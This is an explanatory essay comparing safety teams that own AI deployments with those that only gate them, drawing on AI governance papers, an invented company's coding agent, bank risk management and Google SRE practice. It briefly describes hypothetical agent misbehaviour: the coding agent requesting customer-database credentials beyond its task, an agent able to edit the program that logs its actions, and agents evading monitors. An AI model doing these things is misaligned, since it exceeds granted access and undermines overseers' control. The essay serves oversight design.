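# Whether AI Safety Teams Should Own Deployments or Only Gate Them

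## What does it mean for a safety team to own an AI deployment rather than gate it?

Large AI developers employ safety teams, whose main job is to prevent harm from the company's AI systems, whatever the teams are called. A safety team owns a deployment when it designs, builds and runs the AI system and answers for its failures. If a product team does all of this and the safety team reviews the result, with power to approve, delay or refuse its use, the safety team is gating the deployment. A product team here means any group the company judges mainly on shipping or improving a system, including researchers who train models and use them in-house.

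The choice between owning and gating matters most for the systems that could do the most damage. Some of these are never released to customers, so "deployment" needs a careful definition.

### Deployment and privilege

A company deploys a model when it puts the model to use. It might let customers chat with the model or pay for access to it, or give its own staff an assistant that writes code or searches company files. Deployment also includes placing a model in a test environment where it can act, for instance by running commands or calling other software, but not giving it a test in which it only answers exam questions.

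Use by a company's own staff can count as deployment, although in ordinary speech a company deploys a product when it puts it on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that an internal system is already performing tasks and generating value, unlike a tool still in development. They add that a company that speeds up its research with its best model is already shaping what the public will get later. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, because developing and using a powerful model in-house can endanger the public before any release. The article *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* draws a contrast with other industries, where staff who try out an unreleased product usually cannot hurt outsiders by doing so,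 whereas AI companies have unreleased models write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests.

This seems right for any system that staff rely on for real work. It is less clear for experimental use. A researcher who tries out a half-trained model for an afternoon has hardly deployed it, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper point out that nobody has drawn a clear border between exempt research and everyday operation. Legislators also disagree about how to treat internal use. California's SB 53 explicitly covers it and requires quarterly summaries of its catastrophic risks, while a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally.

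Stix, Pistillo and colleagues note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A safety team that gates only public release has no say over internal use during such a period.

Writers who agree that internal use counts still disagree about which systems are internal. Stix and colleagues count a system as internal only if it is available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Meta's definition, recorded in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), likewise covers only models that are unavailable outside Meta. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if anyone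 can also buy access to it.

Their change is an improvement, but it does not go quite far enough for deciding who should hold power over a system. That question depends on privilege, meaning what a system is technically able to reach or change, such as credentials, code, networks, money or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that answers employees' plain-English questions by querying a data platform of more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. It can also draw on Slack messages and internal documents. OpenAI offers outside developers the same tools that it used to build the agent, so the underlying model is not exclusive to its staff. Answering a question from the finance department is also not on Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks, yet the agent can reach an enormous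 amount of company data.

Internal systems often have more privileges than public products. The company controls the environment and knows the users, so it accepts risks that it would not accept from strangers, and a system with more access can do more valuable work. Kwon and Casper list kinds of access that no customer's chatbot receives, including reading the company's private code, writing experimental code and launching the training runs that produce new models. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues divide access into permission to read, write and execute, and warn that an internal system might have all three over its own weights or the mechanisms meant to oversee it. They call their account speculative because outsiders see so little of internal systems.

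OpenAI's data agent is firmer but less straightforward evidence. According to Xu and colleagues, its access is strictly pass-through, so it can query only the tables that the employee asking the question is already allowed to open. A system with its own credentials is different because it may be able to do things that no single user could.

### Seven decision rights

Control of a system consists of several decision rights, each the recognised power to settle one question about the system. Different people can hold different rights, and companies seldom hand them all over together. Distinguishing seven rights is enough for most purposes.

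Whoever sets requirements decides what the system must and must not do. Charnock and colleagues give examples of what a developer might prohibit, including autonomous deployment of code to production, unsupervised access to customer data, and changes by a model to its own weights. Whoever designs the system chooses how it will meet the requirements, including what it can reach. Building the system means writing the software, and running it means operating it day to day, including granting and revoking access. Monitoring means reading the logs and alerts and judging which of them matter. The last two rights are the power to stop the system and to approve its release to a wider group of users.

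The table below shows who holds each right under three arrangements. In late review, gating begins only after the product team has made the main design choices and set a launch date. In early involvement, safety staff take part from the start, but the product team still builds and runs the system.

| Decision right | Full ownership | Late review | Early involvement without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
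| Set requirements | Safety team | Product team | Safety team for safety requirements, product team for the rest |
| Design | Safety team | Product team | Product team, after hearing the safety team |
| Build | Safety team | Product team | Product team |
| Run | Safety team | Product team | Product team |
| Monitor | Safety team | Product team | Both teams |
| Stop | Safety team | Product team | Either team |
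| Approve release | Safety team, judging its own work | Safety team | Safety team |

A safety team with full ownership of a deployment holds all seven rights, including the right to approve its own work, unless the company gives that right to someone else. Under late review, the team holds only one of the seven and uses it once.

The power to stop deserves a separate row because companies can easily leave it vague. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the controls around an internal coding agent at a generic AI lab, and who exercises each one, from current law and the safety frameworks and reports that real labs publish. It identifies an executive safety officer who may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. It found no named holder for the power to pause or restrict a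 model already in use, or for the policy that sets what a model may access. The paper notes that somebody inside each lab may well hold these powers, but an outsider can't learn from the documents who may restrict a deployment.

### A coding agent at an invented company

Larkfield is an invented company that trains language models and sells access to them. In January, its leaders ask for a coding agent that all 400 of its engineers can use by the end of March. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a written task and edits the company's software without step-by-step instruction. This one can merge code, which means adding its changes to the shared codebase. It also holds production credentials, which give it access to the live systems that serve customers.

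Suppose the safety team owns the agent. Its engineers spend most of January on requirements and design. They decide that the agent will get a new credential for each task, valid for an hour, from a separate service it cannot edit, and that a person must approve any merge that touches the agent's own logs. Engineers outside the team have nothing to use yet, and they complain. The team builds the agent in February, but slowly, because it knows little about Larkfield's release systems. One impatient product group sets up its own coding agent with a borrowed key. Thirty engineers begin a trial of the official agent at the end of the month. In March the agent requests a credential for the customer database while trying to repair a failing test, and the service denies it. The safety engineer on call sees the denial and shuts the agent off within ten minutes. The team then spends four days narrowing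 what the agent may request. By the end of March the agent has 120 users instead of 400, and the team that built it must decide whether it is ready for everyone.

Suppose instead that the developer-tools team, a product team, builds the agent and the safety team reviews it late. A first version works by the second week of January because the tools team gives it a permanent credential copied from an older program. By the end of the month, fifty engineers are using it in what they call a trial, although the agent is already changing live systems. In February the number rises to 250, two other internal tools come to depend on the credential, and the tools team announces a launch on 28 March. The safety team receives the design documents on 10 March. Within a week it finds that the credential opens the customer database and that the agent can merge changes to the program that logs its actions.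 Replacing the credential would take six weeks. The safety team could refuse or delay the launch, but it grants a ninety-day waiver, which is permission to go ahead with a finding unresolved, on condition that a person approves every merge to the logging program. All 400 engineers have the agent on 28 March. If something goes wrong in April, the tools team's on-call engineer will decide whether to turn the agent off.

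Early involvement would have mattered mostly in January. A safety engineer at the first design meeting could have asked for hourly credentials when the change would have taken a few days' work. The tools team might still have said no, and unless the safety team's requirements were binding, nobody could have overruled the tools team before March.

### The three lines

Other industries already have terms for dividing powers like these. In the three lines scheme, business units own the risks they create, a risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the scheme's origins opaque, and Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee, which brings together the world's bank supervisors, suggested something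 similar in 1999. Schuett thinks the first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by Britain's Financial Services Authority or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. Regulators began to recommend the scheme after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence* notes that it became an important part of the Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk. Banks have used the scheme longest and have often complained about it.

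The standard version of the three lines model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which revised it in July 2020 and dropped "of Defense" from the name (IIA, 2020). The lines are roles and need not match departments. People in the first line provide the product and manage its risks, and they stay responsible for those risks even when the company hires specialists to challenge them. The second line supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and stays out of management decisions.

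Under late review at Larkfield, the tools team is the first line and the safety team is the second. If the safety team owns the agent, it moves into the first line, and Larkfield must find someone else to fill the second or leave it empty. The IIA allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles, even in one person, and concedes that the second line is never fully independent of management. Its strict rule applies only to auditors, who must not vouch for any activity they run or have recently run. So a safety team may own a system without breaking the scheme, but the board should not treat that team's opinion of the system as independent assurance.

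Schuett applies the scheme to AI companies, putting research leads and product managers in the first line and risk managers and lawyers in the second. Safety, ethics and policy teams are harder to place. They could do second-line work, but in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and Schuett says companies should arguably not give them that responsibility. The test for legal teams is clearer. They belong to the first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if they only advise. The same test would work for safety staff.

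### Mixtures, and what "safety team" covers

Pure cases are rare. OpenAI's data agent comes fairly close to pure ownership by a product team. VentureBeat reported that two engineers built it, and the data platform group behind it is part of infrastructure. But the agent inherits the company's existing data permissions, so its builders did not have to decide again what each employee may see. Proposals for reform also mix the rights. Stix and colleagues want one internal team to test a model before staff use it and to put the technical limits in place, and a separate board, preferably of outsiders, to decide whether staff may use it. At Larkfield, the safety team could instead own the service that issues credentials, as part of a shared safety layer that every team must use, while the tools team owned the agent.

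The phrase "safety team" also covers several roles, including researchers who study how models behave and test them for dangerous abilities, engineers who build permission systems and monitors, and policy staff who write the rules and risk reports. Their powers differ greatly, and a researcher may discover that an agent evades its monitor but have no authority over the agent. At Larkfield, the person who signs the waiver might be a policy lead who cannot read the agent's code, while the engineer who could revoke its credential in a minute has no recognised right to do so.

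## Why would ownership or gating prevent failures, in principle?

Ownership should prevent failures mainly because the safety team can shape a system before anyone depends on it, while gating should do so mainly because someone with no stake in the design examines the system before launch. Both arguments are plausible. Economists' simple models of approval inside organisations show when a veto stops working.

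### What an owner can do that a reviewer cannot

Some design choices remove a whole class of flaws at once. At Larkfield, the invented company with the coding agent, the safety team's version of the agent got a new credential for each task, valid for an hour. If that credential leaks into a log file or an employee pastes it into a chat, it soon becomes useless, even if nobody finds the leak. With a permanent credential, a reviewer must find every such leak and the tools team must repair it, and any leak the reviewer misses leaves a working credential exposed.

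Builders also know things that reviewers won't find out unless they know what to ask. The engineer who copied the agent's credential from an older program probably had some idea of what else that program could access, but the design documents sent to the safety team in March might have listed only the credential. Builders also remember which parts they wrote in a hurry and which tests they switched off because they kept failing.

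The argument assumes the owner is a competent builder. Larkfield's safety team knew little about the company's release systems, and such a team may introduce flaws that the tools team would have avoided.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer's ignorance matters even when the reviewer has a veto. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone can have full formal authority and very little real authority.

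Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose a project blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each must work harder to raise that probability. The boss's favourite project would earn her B. The subordinate's favourite would earn the boss αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

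The boss has the formal right to choose. If she has learned the values, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his favourite, and she can refuse and get nothing, pick another project blindly and probably lose, or accept and expect αB. She accepts. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The second term covers cases where an uninformed boss rubber-stamps an informed subordinate's choice. If the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate's choice prevails this way in 72% of cases, although the boss could overrule him in every one.

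The model also predicts when the boss will stay ignorant. She investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, so she investigates less the more she trusts the subordinate and the harder he works. A product team with a good record and extensive documentation would get a lighter review. She also investigates less when a decision is urgent or when she has more subordinates, since each additional one makes it harder to learn about any one of them. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Safety staff who review a project late are in much the same position. A subordinate may even gain by waiting to propose a project the boss would dislike, though the delay could make her suspicious.

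The basic model assumes that the project a subordinate recommends never leaves the boss worse off, so approving it is always at least as good as refusing. This assumption fits investments better than safety, where a reviewer may face a system that could do enormous harm. Aghion and Tirole address a similar case in a footnote. If one of the candidate projects would lose the boss money, and the subordinate can give her evidence that she can verify, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. An uninformed reviewer therefore keeps some power by putting the burden of proof on the builder. This works well for a claim such as "the credential expires in an hour", which a reviewer can check in a minute, but badly for "the agent will not try to evade its monitor", which nobody yet has a quick way to verify.

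NASA had the burden of proof the wrong way round when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers refused engineers' requests for images of the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board found that safety staff could generally either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or try to win an argument in committee against people who nearly always had more information. Safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

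One remedy in the model is for the boss to give up her formal authority. The subordinate then works harder to learn about the projects, because nobody can overrule him. He may also share more of what he knows. If she kept her authority and their interests differed enough, he would have reason to hide information that she could use against him.

For an AI company, this is an argument for giving the same people both the knowledge and the power to decide, but it doesn't settle which people. If the product team has the final word, it will be well informed, but the company will lose control over safety. If the safety team owns the system, Larkfield's leaders become the uninformed boss and will tend to approve whatever the safety team recommends. That is less worrying to the extent that the safety team wants what the leaders ought to want, but the leaders would still be approving decisions without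 scrutinizing them.

### Why companies waive late findings

Larkfield's safety team knew what the agent's credential gave access to when it granted the waiver under late review, so ignorance cannot explain the decision. Replacing the credential had become far more expensive since January.

In a variant of the same model, the subordinate may start a project without permission, and the boss can stop it later at a cost. The boss will then stop it only if she gains more than that cost, so she will tolerate smaller losses that she would have prevented at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that Larkfield's leaders think the risk from the credential is as bad as losing three weeks of work. They should approve a repair that takes a few days in January and refuse one that takes six weeks in March, although the danger is the same in both months. On this argument, a company can end up with many waivers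 even if its reviewers are honest, well informed and rational.

In practice the comparison is probably worse than that, because the harm from delay is much easier to see. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about the FDA, which approves drugs in the United States. An agency that misses a deadline can expect a quick and measurable penalty, while the damage from a poor approval is uncertain and emerges slowly, if at all. The paper found that after a 1992 law set review deadlines, approvals clustered just before those deadlines, and the drugs approved at the last moment had more safety problems later. In an earlier analysis by Carpenter, such drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns (Harvard News Office, 2008).

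Other researchers have questioned whether those early findings are robust. But *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern around deadlines that no law imposes. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved just before the end of a month or year, or before a big holiday, had more adverse effects, even among drugs for the same type of disease. Cohen and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the hurry does harm on balance, since patients also benefit from getting drugs sooner. Drug regulators can veto a drug and earn nothing from its sales, so if these results are right, deadlines can still affect a reviewer who is independent of the builder.

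A finding that arrives after launch may not get a decision. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that after new code is merged into the company's main codebase, engineers usually receive warnings about it as tasks. One engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important warning can get lost among trivial ones.

Waivers also tend to last. The shuttle programme listed 4,222 hazards that would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It did so whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. Some of those waivers were surely reasonable, since a spacecraft cannot have a spare of everything. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36% of them had gone ten years without review.

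Competition further increases the losses from delay. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race one another to trades, where time pressure makes risk management more costly. Each firm acts rationally in abandoning it, given what the others do, but all of them end up worse off. If AI companies are in a similar race, a company's gate could weaken because a rival has sped up.

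Ownership addresses only part of this argument. A team that owns a deployment makes most of its safety decisions while changes are easy to make. But if it discovers a serious flaw in March, it faces the same six weeks, and it can grant itself an exception without asking anyone.

### The case for a separate reviewer

People who overlook a threat when they design a system will probably overlook it again when they test it. Larkfield's safety team worried about stolen credentials, so it would carefully test that credentials expire. It might never ask whether a stranger could hide instructions in a bug report and have the agent carry them out with a valid credential. Someone who had not worked on the design might ask that first.

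Builders also want to launch. They have promised a date and spent months on the work, and their colleagues are waiting. A safety team that owns a system acquires these motives too, although we would need evidence to know how much they affect its judgement.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that disagreement itself is useful. *Financial Risk Management*, a 2009 paper on traders and risk managers, cites a result by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik that a decision maker does well to hire an adviser who starts from different beliefs, because such an adviser has more reason to look for information. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* models a manager who selects projects and a colleague who carries them out. If the two want different things, the manager relies more on objective information and the choices become more credible, but the colleague is less motivated to do the work. Reviewers who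 constantly frustrate builders might reduce their motivation in a similar way.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended more than a gate. It wanted an independent engineering authority to be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, while the programme continued to operate and fly the shuttle. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, one board member explains that the programme would have to go to another body and so would not be "deciding its own margins to operate". Another member, Wallace, adds that the authority should be separate from the programme that had the schedule, but could remain inside NASA.

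The safety side would own the requirements and the exceptions to them, and the product side would build and run the system. The board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is weak evidence for this division of authority, because the board chose the Navy's programmes for their success, and they differed from NASA in many other ways, including their training and their openness to dissent.

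### When independent risk managers fail

A reviewer can be separate from the builders, know as much as they do, and still fail to restrain them. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's *Financial Risk Management* tries to explain why bank risk managers did so little before the financial crisis, even though the industry prided itself on such checks. In the paper's model, a trader proposes an investment and a risk manager approves or refuses it.

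The trader chooses between two assets with the same expected value. Asset 1 pays off in one of two equally likely states of the world, and asset 2 pays off in the other. Asset 1 is riskier, so it earns more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards asset 1. Before she chooses, she and the risk manager see a public signal of which state is coming, which is right with probability q, where q is more than one half. After her choice, the risk manager learns the cost of the necessary capital and approves if his expected reward is greater than that cost. If he refuses, both get nothing.

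The trader is tempted when the signal favours asset 2. Asset 1 will then probably fail, but it would pay her more if it succeeded. She makes the right choice if

q · F(q·h₂) · g₂ > (1 − q) · F((1 − q)·h₁) · g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are what the trader gets if asset 1 or asset 2 succeeds, h₁ and h₂ are the corresponding payoffs for the risk manager, and F(x) is the chance that capital costs less than x. Each side of the inequality is the product of the chance that the asset succeeds, the chance that the risk manager approves it, and the trader's reward. The risk manager restrains the trader mostly because she anticipates what he would refuse. If the inequality does not hold, she proposes asset 1 whatever the signal.

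The condition simplifies to g₁/g₂ < (q/(1 − q))² when the cost of capital is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x, and the risk manager earns the same from either asset. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the trader behaves well as long as the risky asset would pay her less than about 5.4 times as much as the other. The limit falls to 2.25 times if the signal is right 60% of the time. Both limits halve if the risk manager's own reward is twice as large for the risky asset.

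Landier and colleagues show more generally that the check weakens when the trader's pay rises more steeply with success, when the risk manager shares more of the upside, and when the risky asset becomes riskier. It can also fail if the trader can offer the risk manager a reward for approval, such as a better job on the trading floor. They propose charging more for capital whenever an investment goes against the signal. In the model, a large enough charge always restores good behaviour, but a bank has to know how much to charge, and market prices understated the risks before the crisis.

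If the product team is the trader and the safety team the risk manager, the most important implication is that a gate can weaken even when the safety team's powers stay the same, because the rewards for launching can grow. Safety staff who own shares in the company also have a stake in launches. Better shared evidence, such as test results that both teams accept, would help because it raises q.

The model fits safety review imperfectly. Its risk manager loses nothing if an investment fails and refuses only because capital is costly, whereas a safety reviewer has no capital to ration and may well fear being blamed for a disaster. A product team can also revise a rejected design and try again, while the trader gets one attempt. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what weakens a gate than for estimating how much each factor weakens it.

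### Counting the flaws that escape

A simple formula puts design, detection and waivers together. Suppose a system would contain N flaws if nobody thought about safety while designing it. Let p be the share that early design prevents, d the share of the remaining flaws that review detects, and w the share of detected flaws that the company waives. The number that escape into use is

N(1 − p)(1 − d(1 − w))

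The values below are invented and serve only as an illustration, with N = 100.

| Arrangement | p | d | w | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Owner that reviews itself | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 32 |
| Owner plus a separate check | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24 |

The late gate finds 50 flaws, but the company repairs only 30 and waives the other 20. The owner that reviews its own work prevents 60 flaws but finds only 8 of the remaining 40, because it tends to overlook in review what it overlooked the first time. A separate check would find 20 of those 40, and the company would repair 16.

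Ownership does well here largely because 0.6 is a generous value for p, the share of flaws the safety team prevents. The self-reviewing owner lets through 80(1 − p) flaws, so it does worse than the late gate, which lets through 70, when p is below 0.125. A gate that grants no waivers lets through only 50, and the owner does worse than that when p is below 0.375. Someone who expects a safety team's designs to prevent a quarter of all flaws should therefore rank the gate without waivers first, the owner second and the gate with waivers last.

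Even a late reviewer who detected every flaw would let 40 through if the company waived 40% of them, which is worse than the self-reviewing owner. The assumption that the owner never waives its own findings matters much less, because if the owner waived 40% of them, about 35 flaws would escape instead of 32.

The value of the separate check is less certain. The table assumes that it detects half of the remaining flaws, as the late gate does, but early design probably removes the obvious flaws and leaves the subtle ones. If the check found only 30% of these, about 30 flaws would escape, and the check would hardly be worth doing. Banks are a good source of realistic values for d, because bank supervisors expect people who did not build a model to test it.

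The formula does not weight flaws by severity, so a confusing error message counts as much as access to the customer database. A gate would look better if reviewers waived only trivial findings, and worse if the most serious flaws were also the most deeply embedded and therefore the hardest to repair in March.

The owner's total also leaves out the effects of delay. Larkfield's safety team built its agent so slowly that one impatient group set up its own, and that second agent's flaws would not appear in the total.

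Finally, some flaws appear only in use, like the Larkfield agent's unexpected request for access to the customer database. Whether such a flaw leads to a failure depends largely on who is reading the logs and whether that person is allowed to switch the system off.

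## What has security engineering learned from reviewing late and from building the protection itself?

Software teams that need outside approval for changes tend to release more slowly and have no fewer failures. Some shared tools, however, have removed most flaws of a particular type. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary outages and coding errors, so it bears on disasters only indirectly.

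### Approval by outsiders

The largest body of evidence on gating comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Many of its early results appeared in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. According to getAbstract, the book draws on four years of research and 23,000 survey responses.

The surveys use four measures of performance, which respondents report for the main application they work on. The two speed measures are how often the organisation releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users. The two stability measures are how long the service takes to recover from an incident and what percentage of changes degrade the service and need a repair.

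In *Accelerate*, approval by an outside manager or committee correlated with slower changes, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Organisations that required approval only for high-risk changes performed neither better nor worse than others, which is more relevant to a safety team that wants to review only the most dangerous systems.

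In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people, respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Low performers, who made up 12% of the sample, typically released changes between once a month and once every six months. They reported that about half of these changes failed, against 15% or fewer in every other group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals could do harm by slowing the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more.

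*Accelerate* found no correlation between approval boards and failed changes, although organisations with boards should have more failures overall if approval leads to larger batches and larger batches fail more. The effect of batch size may be weak, or reviewers may catch enough bad changes to offset it, in which case faster review would do some good.

The 2.6 figure also can't show that approval boards make teams worse. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to bad releases, so the poor performance may have come first. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also did worse. DORA blames this partly on heavy process and partly on tightly connected systems, which would make releases difficult whoever approved them.

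DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that engineers have a colleague on the same team review each change, that automated tests catch errors early, and that companies build security controls into their platforms instead of checking for them by hand. This advice still rests on the 2019 survey. DORA's newer research has focused on AI, and Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises one finding as faster delivery, often with less stability. That is a reason for some caution about peer review, because a coding agent can produce changes much faster than a colleague can read them.

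### Why the surveys reveal little about disasters

Disasters are so rare that a survey of this size could easily miss it if outside approval halved their number. Suppose 500 teams need approval and 500 do not, and approval cuts each team's yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The first group would average two or three disasters a year and the second five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

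The stability measures also track how often changes fail, rather than how much harm they do. A five-minute slowdown and a wiped database each count as one failed change. A leaked credential might not count at all, because the service keeps working. The survey would have counted the launch of Larkfield's coding agent as a success, despite the agent's permanent credential.

Self-reporting adds further problems. Respondents estimate their failure rates without knowing about every failure. The same person describes both the approval process and the results, so an engineer frustrated with the approval board may describe both as worse than they are.

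Finally, Fowler points out in *My Foreword to Accelerate* that the book covers only the period from when an engineer commits a change until it is live in production. It therefore bears on the approval of individual changes, of which a team may make several a day. If DORA is right, Larkfield should not make safety staff sign off on every small change to its agent. The surveys do not address whether safety staff should have a veto over giving the agent production credentials in the first place.

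### Google's route from reviews to frameworks

Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) are software engineers who run services that other engineers built. Their main concern is keeping services available, so they are not a safety team in the sense that matters for AI. But they have tried late review, early involvement and ownership of shared tools, and explained why they moved from each to the next.

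Google's *Introduction* to SRE, by the founder of its SRE organisation, starts with a conflict common in older companies. Developers want to launch features, while operations staff, who have to deal with outages, want nothing to change. Operations staff therefore set up launch reviews, which may grow to check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers soon learn to avoid these reviews by describing a release as an incremental update, switching on a feature with a setting, or dividing a product so that fewer of its parts need review. Larkfield's tools team did much the same when it called the use of its agent by 250 engineers a trial.

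Google's answer to this conflict is the error budget. The business decides how reliable a service must be. If the target is 99.99%, the service may be unavailable 0.01% of the time, and developers can use that allowance for risky launches. Once they have used it up, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* prescribes a freeze on all changes except urgent security and bug fixes until the allowance has room again or a new period begins. This is still a gate, but the two sides agree on the rule before anyone has a launch date to defend, and measured downtime determines when it applies. But the *Introduction* admits that developers might not accept a freeze unless management insists.

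An AI company could not budget for model thefts in this way, because one might be too many. It could perhaps budget for warning signs, such as an agent requesting access it should not have, but someone would then have to show that these signs predict serious failures.

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review, the original method by which SREs took over a service. One to three SREs study the service and compare it with a checklist, which might include whether an update affects too much of the system at once or whether the service reports its errors. They negotiate improvements with the developers, and both teams carry them out. The SREs then train their colleagues and gradually take over running the service.

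The review is thus a gate with an unusual penalty, which is that developers have to keep running the service themselves if SREs decline to take it on. SREs do not necessarily stop a launch, and the service has usually launched already. Developers have a reason to make the improvements because more teams want SRE support than can have it.

Reviews of launched services were limited because users already depended on the design. Google therefore began to involve site reliability engineers (SREs) in the design of services that seemed important enough. An SRE who is present when developers choose an imperfect design knows the tradeoffs and the reasons for them, which makes later disputes less likely. SREs can also recommend existing components while the developers are still deciding what to build.

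Early involvement did not reduce the work. Bringing each service under SRE management took two or three SREs for two or three quarters. The number of services grew as Google split large programs into many small ones, and experienced SREs were hard to hire. Developers also kept building the same features in slightly different ways. Several teams had written logging systems that did the same job in the same language, and SREs could not easily copy an improvement from one service to the others.

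The third approach was to build the common parts of a service once. SREs created frameworks that include logging, monitoring and protection against overload, and developers write the part specific to their product. When something breaks, SREs can look after the platform while developers deal with bugs in their own code. A single SRE can usually bring a service built on a framework under SRE management in one quarter. Services that never receive SRE support can still use the frameworks and get later improvements to them.

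The SREs gained the authority to design, build and run the shared layer, and gave up most of their involvement in individual products. Google still used all three approaches when this account appeared. The account gives no outage figures for any of them, so the case for frameworks rests on staffing numbers and the engineers' own judgement. It is also about a decade old, and Google has since published a completely rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book it comes from.

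### Giving back the pager

SREs can also return a service they have taken on. Google limits their operational work to half their time and sends the excess back to the developers, for example by reassigning bugs or putting developers on call. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the extreme case, in which the SREs "give back the pager" and the developers alone respond to emergencies until the service meets the SREs' standards. This seldom happens and is usually temporary, but the possibility of having to get up at night for their own service gives developers a stake in how it is built.

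Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes two longer separations between SREs and the teams they supported. In one, SREs supported a group that protected Google's products from abuse. The group needed to deploy new defences quickly when a product was attacked, but the SREs kept asking for deeper analysis of each change. Over several years, the group formed its own infrastructure team, called Ares, which learned production skills from the SREs and rebuilt the common systems. The SREs then stopped vetting new features and focused on the underlying infrastructure. Google reports that development became faster and reliability did not suffer.

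In this case, the people under review were protecting users, and delay left users exposed, so a gate is not always the cautious option. A safety team that needed approval to change its own monitors during an incident would be in a similar position.

In the other case, SREs had supported a revenue-critical data pipeline for a decade, but relations broke down while the developers were building its replacement. Google disbanded two SRE teams and gave the old system to the developers. The developers understood its internals better and solved problems faster, although they struggled at first with the operational work. The case offers some support for having the people who know a system best run it, even when they have no special training in reliability.

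### Do late fixes cost more?

Google's engineers justify early involvement partly by the familiar rule that bugs are cheaper to fix when found earlier. Larkfield's waiver for its agent's credential relied on the same reasoning. However, surprisingly little evidence supports the claim as a general rule.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined the claim that issues become harder to fix the longer they are left. It traced nearly every citation it found to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work. Boehm's data came from large projects of the 1970s and suggested that the cost of a fix could rise a hundredfold before delivery. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources based on real projects, and the underlying data were generally unavailable. One later paper listed nine "studies" in support of the claim, but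 four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's book reported real project data.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on each find-and-fix task by the number of defects it dealt with. The table gives the results for the earliest and latest checks with enough data.

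| Where the defect arose | Typical (median) minutes, earliest to latest check | Minutes for the slowest tenth, earliest to latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 to 11 | 32 to 46 |
| Planning | 8 to 24 | 35 to 53 |
| Requirements | 13 to 24 | 42 to 126 |
| Design | 11 to 14 | 37 to 44 |
| Code | 10 to 16 | 35 to 60 |
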